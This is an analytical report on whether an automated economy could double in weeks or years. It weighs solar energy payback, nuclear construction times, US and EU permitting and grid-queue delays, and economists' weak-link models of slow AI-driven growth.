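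Adding up 36 such processes raises the effective payback time from 10.4 days to about 19, and the doubling time from one week to 13 days. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate each plant's mass and how long robots would take to build it. The estimated build time was two or three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest furnaces. With construction and supply-chain delays included, the grid could double every 16 days.

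| Design | Payback time | Doubling time from payback alone | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the factories, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Beside the factories, with storage | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

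Building the panels beside the factories speeds growth less than the payback times suggest. The first and last designs differ sixfold in payback time but less than twofold in doubling time, because panels with short payback times still need factories, which take time to build.

Estimates that a whole plant could be built in two or three weeks are very optimistic, since even the fastest large factories now take about six months. But slower construction lengthens the doubling time less than one might expect. By the same method, the doubling time would be about 33 days if every factory took six months to build, and about seven weeks if each took a year. Binder also repeated the calculation using the amount of capital that today's industries need, without any delays, and got 32 days.

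### Would the design work?

The design requires a perovskite film that lasts a year outdoors, which manufacturers haven't yet produced at scale. Moisture ruins perovskites, and the film has only thin layers of aluminium oxide and plastic to keep water out. Small laboratory cells of this two-layer type have reached 28% efficiency, but large panels are usually much less efficient than the best laboratory cells.

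Early panel failure matters less in a fast-growing system because most of the panels are new. In a system that doubles every 16 days, fewer than a tenth of the panels are more than two months old, so few would be lost if the films failed at that age. If the economy doubled once a year, films that lasted one year would need constant replacement. Replacing the entire grid every year would still take only about 3% of its energy output, although this figure leaves out the machinery and labour needed to handle the waste.

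Weather is a more obvious weakness, because a light film stapled to the ground has to survive wind, hail, sand and floods. If dirt, clouds or damage halved its output, the panel's part of the payback time would rise from 1.8 to 3.6 days. Twelve hours of storage covers an ordinary night but not several cloudy days. Storing three days of output would lengthen the total payback time to about 20 days, which would slow growth but not prevent it.

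Seasons affect solar output more in some places than in others. Ember finds that 6 kW of panels and a 17 kWh battery for each kilowatt of constant demand could meet 97% of that demand in Las Vegas but only 62% in Birmingham, England. *Harnessing the Sun* finds that solar and batteries can fairly easily provide power for 95–99% of hours in the tropics, where output changes mainly between day and night. A fast-growing economy would therefore put its first factories in sunny regions and supply power to cloudier ones through long-distance lines.

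The batteries are unproven too, because they depend on the catalyst that researchers haven't run for a full year. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, which lowers the share of energy recovered from 55% to 50%. Lithium-ion batteries recover 85–90% but need about ten times as much material. If they also took ten times as much energy to make, the whole system would need around four weeks to produce as much energy as it took to build.

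No one has mass-produced the complete system, so its energy cost could be well above Binder's estimate. Researchers are still assembling data on how factories would make such films. *Life-Cycle Assessment of Innovative Industrial Processes for Photovoltaic Production* (2025), a review of perovskite panels and roll-to-roll printing, notes that earlier reviews compared finished devices rather than manufacturing processes. Binder warns against taking his precise numbers too seriously, but argues that ten days is roughly right because many materials contribute to the total and no single error would dominate. Even if every step took ten times as much energy as he assumes, the grid could double in about 12 weeks, before counting delays.

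The more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only energy. It shows that an energy system could supply enough power to double itself in weeks, but not that the rest of the economy could keep up. In Binder's leaner version of today's economy, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of about five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth. For the whole economy to double in weeks, nearly all of its industries would have to improve, not just solar power.

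Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose minimum production times are much harder to work out from physics. He assumes there are plenty of robots to build his solar grid. If the number of robots could double only every six months, they would soon run short, however quickly the panels generated the energy used to make them. Some scarce elements would also run short as the system grew, though not in the first few doublings.

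The design is therefore best read as evidence that energy payback need not prevent the roughly annual doubling that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. With today's solar technology, energy payback is almost slow enough to prevent that doubling. Panels and storage would need to improve by only a factor of a few to remove this limit, far less than the design assumes.

### Fission and fusion

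Binder estimates that fossil fuels, nuclear power and solar would all have energy payback times of days to weeks at their physical limits, so nuclear power could in principle match solar. He chose solar mainly because fossil fuels are finite and polluting, and reactors take years to build.

The cost of waiting follows from the payback time T and the construction time L. If builders spend energy evenly during construction, the fastest possible growth rate is

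g = ln(1 + L/T) ÷ L

If reactors took 39 months to build, like Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in Japan, and then generated the energy used to build them in one month, a nuclear system could double every seven months at best. If generating that energy took a year, doubling would take 19 months. Nuclear power could therefore double about once a year if reactors took much less energy to build, but it couldn't double in weeks unless builders also finished them far sooner. If reactors took one year to build and one month to generate the energy used to build them, the system could double every three months.

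The case for fission is that it provides power when and where people need it. In a Brookings podcast (2024), former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz called nuclear power one of the main options for this and said fission reactors could become safer and cheaper. Reliable power is valuable to an economy that runs its factories around the clock. Wiring, transmission and storage account for more than four-fifths of the payback time in Binder's solar grid, and a reactor next to a factory would avoid much of that. In his comparison at 2030 costs, nuclear power also grows slightly faster than solar with four-hour batteries (0.50 against 0.45 per year), although construction lags would probably reverse the order.

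Smaller reactors built in factories could narrow the gap in construction time. Robots could assemble the parts in parallel, leaving only final installation to be done on site. But the industry would first have to show that it can make such reactors quickly and in large numbers, as solar manufacturers have already done with panels.

Fusion is harder to assess because no one has built a fusion power station. Moniz said it was moving quickly from science fiction towards reality, and better AI control of the hot plasma may help. Binder expects fusion plants to take even longer to build than fission plants, since they would also be large and complicated. That is a reasonable guess for current designs, but it could be wrong for a compact reactor suited to mass production. Until one exists, fusion can't be the basis for an estimate of how fast energy supply could grow.

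An economy growing as fast as possible could combine several energy sources. It could use existing fossil plants for the first doubling, build solar in sunny regions as quickly as factories could make the panels, and add reactors where winters are dark and transmission lines would be long.

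## Permits, grid connections and political consent

Binder's growth rates leave out the time companies spend waiting for permission to build, which can be longer than construction. SunZia, a 550-mile transmission line built to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 15 years to approve and roughly three to build.

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review and first approval | 2008 to January 2015 | over 6 years |
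| New Mexico's refusal, new route and approval | 2018 to 2022 | 4 years |
| Second federal review, for the new route | 2021 to May 2023 | 2 years |
| Construction | September 2023 to 2026 (planned) | about 3 years |
| Lawsuit by tribes and conservation groups | from January 2024 | alongside construction |

SunZia is an extreme case because it crossed federal land in two states and had to avoid a missile range and a wildlife refuge. Most projects need much less review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions on permits. An agency writes a full environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects, and a shorter assessment if it expects none or is unsure. According to a 2014 official estimate, fewer than 1% of decisions need the full statement and about 95% need neither document.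 Completing a review does not in itself grant a permit (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The table gives typical times for the slower steps. The figures for impact statements come from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, and those for lawsuits come from the Breakthrough Institute. The grid figures are from Berkeley Lab, as reported by the American Public Power Association.

| Step in the United States | Time | Period |
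|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | median 3.5 years | completed 2010–2018 |
| Grid request to signed agreement | median over 3 years | 2025 |
| Grid request to operation | median over 5 years | 2025 |
| Licence for the Vogtle reactors | just under 4 years | 2008–2012 |
| Environmental review to end of appeal, if someone sues | average 4.2 years | 2013–2022 |

These times overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. Agencies won about four-fifths of the appeals. A lawsuit therefore usually delays a project rather than stopping it, but lenders may refuse to fund construction until the lawsuit ends.

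The European Commission reported in 2022 that some EU member states took up to nine years to approve a wind farm and up to four and a half to approve a solar farm on open land. A 2023 directive set limits of two years for most onshore projects and one year in areas that governments choose in advance. A change in the law sped up approvals in Germany, which in 2022 declared renewable energy to be in the overriding public interest. Its yearly approvals of onshore wind rose from about 4 GW to about 14 GW by 2024.

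Chinese authorities have 60 days from receiving a full environmental report to decide on it, though developers need longer than that to prepare one. The central government approved ten or eleven reactors a year from 2022 to 2025. Residents of China also have fewer ways to challenge a national project in court.

### The queue for the American grid

A new power station can overload lines far away, so a grid operator has to study its effects before connecting it. At the end of 2025, plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting to connect to American grids, about one and a half times the capacity of all the country's existing power stations. The queue had peaked at nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier.

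Most of this capacity will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. Some developers fail to get land, buyers or loans, and others leave when they learn what grid upgrades will cost. Many requests were speculative, because filing one cost little and held a place in the queue. The size of the queue is therefore a poor measure of how many good projects the grid is holding up. The speculative requests do, however, slow down the studies for everyone else.

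Waiting times for grid connections have begun to fall. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a queue of 1,919 GW at the end of June 2026. Plants that started operating in the first half of the year had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025. Developers who gave up did so after 21 months, compared with 40 months in 2024, which suggests that grid operators now identify hopeless projects earlier. The industry group Advanced Energy United (2026) puts the 2005 median at 20 months, so the wait is still almost three times as long as it was then.

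Gas capacity in the grid connection queue rose by two-thirds in 18 months, to 305 GW, while solar, wind and storage requests shrank. Many of those gas plants will have to wait for turbines after they clear the queue.

### Rules for very large customers

Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab, and their owners want connections faster than utilities are used to providing them. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to standardize connections for customers of 20 megawatts (MW) or more, according to the law firm White & Case. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with orders giving six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their existing rules or propose new ones, including services for customers willing to cut their use when the grid is short of power. In its order to PJM, which runs the grid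 in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, FERC (2026) suggested a threshold of 50 MW.

FERC left the states in charge of choosing, siting and permitting power plants. Soon afterward, in October, it rejected most of a PJM proposal that would have let the grid operator cut off large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. The commission found that the proposal intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

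PJM filed another plan on 16 November. It would study power plants and large customers together and cut the projected study time from two years to one, according to PJM (2026). Developers would have to show earlier that they have the money and are ready to build. PJM asked for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days, so approval would come in 2027 at the earliest unless FERC acted much sooner than requested. Miller (2026) objects in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined queue would slow down both generators and customers. Miller speaks for an association of corporate electricity buyers, but the worry is reasonable, since a delay on one side of a joint study could hold up the other.

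PJM also has a temporary fast track for up to ten large power projects a year. Each must exceed 250 MW, have state siting approval and be able to start within three years. The newsletter Energy Central reports that a project could go from application to agreement in about ten months. Critics fear that the fast track favours utilities and takes staff away from the ordinary queue.

Forecasts of demand are as unreliable as the list of planned power stations. PJM had intended to buy 6,800 MW of emergency supply for data centres, but Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the purchase might be as small as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build only one data centre, so utilities that planned for every request would build far too much.

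Some of the caution is justified by physical risks to the grid. On 22 July 2026, data centres using nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the network. It was the largest such shift in PJM's history, and PJM says the series of events that included it affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. Operators handled it safely, but adding large customers without studying them first could lead to grid failures that cause much longer delays than the studies.

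### Going around the grid

A developer can build quickly by supplying its own power, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in Memphis. xAI says it built its first data centre there in 122 days in 2024, inside an empty factory. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them without an air permit, arguing that temporary equipment was exempt, while residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones started.

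Developers elsewhere have waited for the grid. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility could not power them until it completed upgrades due in 2028. In an economy that doubled every year, leaving a finished building idle for three years would forfeit growth worth seven times the building's value. Waiting three years before construction would cost far less, because it would tie up little besides the land.

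Many companies now plan to follow xAI. In early 2026 the research firm Cleanview counted 46 American data centres, with a planned capacity of 56 GW, whose developers intended to build their own power plants. These are still plans, and the developers also have to find turbines. On-site power avoids the wait for a grid study, but a gas plant still needs an air permit and a local government willing to accept it.

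Connecting a data centre beside an existing power station is a middle course. In July 2026 Texas regulators approved a second 260 MW data centre behind the grid connection of the Goodnight wind farm. The developer, Crusoe, must be ready to cut 525.5 MW of demand across both data centres, although the wind farm produces at most 265.5 MW. Crusoe objected, but the regulators held that cutting off only one data centre would not keep the wind farm's output available to the grid, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

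Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator agreed to allow new connections if the owners provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

### New laws on permits and reactors

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (CBS News, 2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. Senators had introduced the bill on 30 September and passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November (Johansson, *Senate Permitting Bill*, 2026). According to *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026), the bill tightened timelines for reviews under NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, changed Clean Water Act reviews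 and narrowed access to the courts. It also made data centres pay for costs that their demand creates.

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries warned that the bill would cut the time people have to sue over a project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). A shorter deadline would let lenders know sooner whether a project faces a challenge, but it wouldn't make judges decide cases any faster. Nobody can yet measure how much time the bill would save. Congress set a two-year limit for impact statements in 2023, but three years later both parties still thought the process was too slow.

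The federal government can also stop a permitted project after construction has started. In August 2025 it halted Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, and a judge allowed work to resume a month later. The text of NEPA doesn't specify when an agency may change or revoke its approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. The bill, which the House passed in December 2025, was written to restrict such reversals. If investors expect each new government to cancel projects the last one approved, faster approvals will do less to speed up construction.

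Reactor licensing has already become faster. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The commission's staff originally scheduled 27 months for their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, but completed it in December 2025, 18 months after accepting the application. The reactor still needs a separate licence to operate, so 18 months isn't directly comparable with the four years for Vogtle, whose licence covered both construction and operation.

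### What AI can and can't shorten

AI can do much of the desk work in these processes, such as drafting environmental reports, checking applications for missing information, sorting public comments and running grid studies. The clearest measured time saving comes from the Midwestern grid operator MISO, which reported in 2025 that new software had reproduced in 10 days a study that originally took 686 days. The software automated engineering calculations and had an existing study to copy, so this result is an upper limit on the time it would save in practice. Several other operators are adopting similar tools.

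Other steps take time because the law gives people a chance to respond. Prince William County in Virginia held a 27-hour meeting in December 2023 before approving a site for up to 37 data centres. In August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. Software could have caught the mistake, but it could not have shortened the notice period. Court cases, elections and negotiations with landowners also go only as fast as the people involved, and some wildlife surveys have to cover a full breeding season.

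Governments can change these steps faster than engineers can speed them up. In April 2025 the Interior Department gave itself 14 days to complete environmental assessments for certain energy projects, and it approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11. Such assessments usually take months, and the department needed no new technology to finish this one sooner. The mine was an easy case, though, because it reopened old workings and disturbed only about three acres of new land.

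### How much could waiting slow growth?

A permit application ties up no steel or machines, so a long wait would hardly affect steady growth if developers applied far enough ahead. But the faster the growth, the larger the economy they would have to plan for. When energy use doubles every 32 years, a developer facing a five-year wait has to propose projects for an economy about 11% larger than today's. If the economy doubles every year, those projects have to serve an economy 32 times as large, and officials have to review 32 times as many projects or much bigger ones.

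If companies instead don't plan ahead and apply only for what the economy can build at the time, the wait acts like a construction lag. The table adds this wait to a half-year lag on all capital, using the delay equation given earlier and Binder's central rate of 0.79 per year.

| Wait for permits | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 0.42 | 20 months |
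| 2 years | 0.34 | 2 years |
| 5 years | 0.23 | 3 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4½ years |

A ten-year wait for every piece of capital is a pessimistic assumption, because most machines need no permit of their own. Even with that wait, the economy would double faster than China's electricity supply did when it was growing fastest. Delays alone therefore can't hold an automated economy to today's growth rates, but refusals can, and so can a fixed limit on how many projects officials can approve each year. If an agency can handle only a constant number of equally large projects each year, growth becomes linear, however short the wait for each one.

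Forethought, introducing an interview with Binder, describes his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. The result accounts for the cost of complying with rules, because his 2017 data include what American firms already spend on safety and pollution equipment. Long waits for approval would still make doubling slower than that, unless developers apply years ahead and officials keep up with the applications.

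### Would competition remove the restrictions?

The scale of construction is a good reason to expect regulation to limit growth. In an economy that doubles every year, each year's construction equals everything that already exists. More people would live near a building site, and they would have less time to get used to it. Opposition to data centres is an early sign of how they might react. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of these were delays, and a few huge projects dominate the totals, but opposition seems to have grown along with construction.

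Binder replies that restrictions would be hard to sustain because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to restrict the technology, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing it, and the temptation to break the agreement would remain.

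The history of nuclear power counts against this view. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, partly because of regulation and partly because demand was weak and interest rates were high. They did not resume ordering, even though France was successfully building dozens of reactors over the same years. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum and has imported French electricity ever since. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China stopped approving inland reactors for more than a decade, although it was competing with the United States in almost every industry.

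Housing supports half of Binder's argument, since construction did move to the more permissive state. Texas has recently approved about twice as many homes a year as California, despite having fewer people. After the 2020 census, Texas gained two seats in Congress and California lost one. Yet California waited until 2025 to exempt most new housing in cities from its 1970 environmental review law. Losing people and political power to a rival was slow to change the rules, partly because existing homeowners benefited from the housing shortage.

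But these contests were over modest gains. Cheaper electricity or housing might make a country a few percent richer, while the lead of Binder's rival would double every year. The pressure on Germany in 2022 was closer to that. After Russia cut its gas deliveries, the German parliament let authorities skip environmental impact assessments for gas import terminals, and the first one opened at Wilhelmshaven in December, about seven months after construction began. Yet the government kept the country's last three nuclear reactors running for only three and a half months beyond their planned closure. Governments can remove restrictions quickly in an emergency, but they may still keep the ones that matter most to their supporters.

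World output could grow rapidly even if most countries refused to take part. Suppose a permissive region starts with a tenth of the world's industry and doubles its output every year while output elsewhere stays constant. World output then doubles in three and a half years. If the region starts with 1%, doubling world output takes less than seven years. These times exclude the several years the region would first need to complete its own changeover.

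The weak point in Binder's reply is that a small permissive country would need supplies from the restrictive ones. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the few governments that control such supplies agreed to restrict them, they could hold back everyone else for years without policing every factory. Each would need to trust the others to do the same, and that trust is least likely between the United States and China. If only one of those two restricted automation, competition would probably end the restriction within a few doublings, because that country could see itself falling further behind each year. Limits adopted by both could last as long as those on nuclear power have.

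## The economists' case for slow growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, as Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Their main argument is that people will go on doing some essential tasks for decades, and that those tasks will hold back all the others. This argument has little to do with permits, turbines or energy. If they are right, a fully automated economy is a long way off, however fast it could grow once it existed.

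### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that firms can't replace by doing more of other tasks, so the slowest of them limits total output. The economist Michael Kremer named his version of this idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Similarly, if a factory makes a product in 1,000 steps and each step goes right 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the products are free of faults. At 99.99% per step, 90% are.

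Computers are the standard historical example of a technology that improved rapidly without raising the rate of economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% a year over that period.

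Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for weak links:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can use one task in place of another. When σ is zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one steering wheel. When σ is 0.3, a 10% fall in a task's relative cost leads firms to use only about 3% more of it. If σ is below one, every task is essential.

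With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the economy does two units of each task, output is 1. If machines then do ten times as much of the first task, output rises to 1.82. If they do an infinite amount of it, output rises only to 2, because the amount of the second task hasn't changed.

In general, if tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

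(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and by about 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work makes up a third of GDP. Making it free would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by just under 20% if σ is 0.3.

There is decent evidence that σ is below one. A review of studies on how easily firms swap workers for machines found an average of about 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ, because the studies also pick up firms automating new tasks. Computers fit the pattern too, since their share of business income fell from 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0% even as they multiplied. But these studies measure what happens when machines can do only some of the work, so they provide little evidence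 about a machine that can do all of it.

### If people must still do one task in 20

The formula for free tasks assumes that everyone stays in the same job, but in practice the people who did those tasks can move to the ones that remain.

In Binder's example, people still do one task in 20, and output can grow twentyfold once everyone has moved to that task. That figure is exact if the tasks are equally long and firms need them in fixed proportions, in which case the ceiling is 1 ÷ (1 − x), where x is the automated share of tasks. If σ is above zero, firms can also replace some of the human task with free automated ones, so the ceiling is higher.

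The table shows how many times output could grow if machines did all the other tasks at no cost.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 19 |

Retraining therefore matters as much as automation. With 5% of tasks still unautomated, output could grow 72-fold if all workers could move into the remaining jobs, but less than fourfold if none could. Actual growth would fall in between, because some of those jobs would take years to learn.

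Binder's reply to the weak-links argument relies on workers moving. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time the economy has grown twentyfold, or a little over four doublings.

### Estimates based on past automation

The best-known low estimate came from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of work tasks, that using it would be profitable within ten years for just under a quarter of those, and that it would cut their cost by around 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about two-thirds of a percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect froze AI's abilities at their 2023 level. This is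 a fair criticism of the estimate as a forecast, and it means the figure doesn't apply to an economy with AGI.

Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at a pace based on history. Official statistics cover output, capital and labour, but nobody records the share of tasks that machines do, so they estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. Among the industries they studied, it shrank fastest in computer manufacturing, at 4.2% a year.

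They find that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people improve little. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

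The reliance on ChatGPT is a serious weakness, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results in the January 2026 version of the paper. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The headline result has also changed. In the January version, the loss from freezing automation was 134% of productivity growth, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, attributes around half of economic growth to automation. These problems don't clearly favour the optimists, though. Slower automation in the past would imply a slower acceleration in the future under Jones and Tonetti's formula.

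### Slow growth on the way to full automation

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research. Growth therefore accelerates, but very slowly. In the January version, income per person is only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060.

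The paper has since changed, mainly because Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3. Jones presented newer figures in a talk in May.

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Income above trend in 2080 | 55% | 35% | 38% |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve as fast as computers | – | 9.6% | 13% |

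The first three rows assume that automation continues its historical pattern. Jones and Tonetti model three long-run outcomes for that case. In one, machines eventually do every task, and growth explodes. In another, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In the third, the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Income follows almost the same path in all three for 75 years, so slow growth over the coming decades doesn't depend on any task being impossible to automate.

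Most of the delay comes from the slow start. The January version includes a rule of thumb for how long an explosion takes:

time = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × g)

Here g is the initial growth rate, and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With Φ at 1.4 and g at 0.014 per year, income becomes infinite after 178 years. With the same Φ and g at 0.69 per year, the rate at which Binder's economy doubles annually, it would become infinite in less than four years. With the lower elasticity of the March version, Φ is 0.95, and growth rises gradually towards 19% a year instead of exploding.

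The last row of the table shows a much faster case, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere". At 13% a year, income doubles in less than six years, about as fast as China's electricity supply did in its best decade. In the simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, and actual American growth has averaged much less since then, so its dates are too early even if it is right about the future.

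In a related paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. To show how long that can take, he cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Can industry grow by itself?

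In January 2026, a manufacturing engineer challenged the twentyfold ceiling in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*. The formula 1 ÷ (1 − x) assumes that every sector has to grow together, but factories could produce ten times as much without farms growing ten times as much corn or lawyers filing ten times as many lawsuits. The engineer pictures the economy as a network of processes that supply one another. A part of the network that makes nearly all its own inputs, such as mining combined with machine-building, could grow while hospitals and schools stayed the same size. It would buy the few things it couldn't make, such as computer chips, from the rest of the economy.

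A commenter replied that the network is too dense to split, because almost everything depends, within three steps, on steel, concrete, copper wire and other staples. A self-contained industrial economy in the Australian outback would have to make all of these about as cheaply as the rest of the world does, so it would need to be as large as a big country's economy. The engineer conceded that the ceiling would hold at first, but expected it to stop applying once the automated part could supply most of its own needs.

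The commenter is right about the connections, but they don't rule out fast growth. Binder's input-output tables already include them, and his fastest-growing economy expands all the industries that supply one another but leaves out what households consume. He therefore argues that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect how fast industry can grow. The ceiling depends on the share of industrial tasks that need people, which could be much smaller than the share across the whole economy. Purchased parts can also limit growth, though. If chipmakers outside the automated sector can't expand, they hold it back just as a shortage of human workers would.

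### Where the two sides disagree

The low forecasts take the pace of automation from history, while the high ones start with an economy that is already fully automated, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Once machines do every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, output is proportional to capital, as it is in Binder's, and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti's data can't be used to estimate how fast a fully automated economy would grow, or Binder's to predict when there will be one.

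The disagreement is about how quickly machines will take over the tasks that people still do. Once human tasks limit output, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that output per worker grows at about the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, divided by (1 − σ). To double output every year with σ at 0.3, people's share of tasks would have to shrink by nearly 40% a year. In the past it has shrunk by 1.7% a year, which supports growth of only about 2.4%. Anyone who expects an industrial explosion before full automation must believe that AI will speed up automation almost 30-fold, or that the economy can double several times before human tasks limit output.

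In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) gives reasons why history could be a poor guide. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. And its parameters come from several decades of data, in which the past three to five years count for little. Coey suggests adding "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment, but doesn't build that model or estimate its results.

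The point about targeted research is the most persuasive. As other tasks become cheap, the remaining human tasks account for most of the cost of production, so the reward for automating them keeps rising. But these tasks remain because they are hard to automate, and a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040, and interprets Jones's slower case as implying that the robots arrive in the 2040s or later. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The logic is sound, since robots can multiply in a way that people can't. The date is much less certain,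 as it rests partly on the assumption that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones.

### Which industrial tasks could stay human?

Jones and Tonetti list five tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Industry doesn't need the first three to expand. It could avoid much of the rewiring by putting up new buildings designed for robots. Industry does need negotiation, but the amount doesn't have to grow with output, because a single deal can cover 20 factories as easily as one.

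Handling soft materials may be a more serious bottleneck. Commenters under the LessWrong post mention that Tesla struggled to get robots to handle flexible sheets, and that wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable in vehicles and machines, still require people. Engineers can redesign products to avoid these tasks. Rigid metal conductors can replace many cables, and refrigerator makers already form insulating foam inside the cavity instead of fitting sheets by hand. Such changes can take years, but they don't require robots to match human hands.

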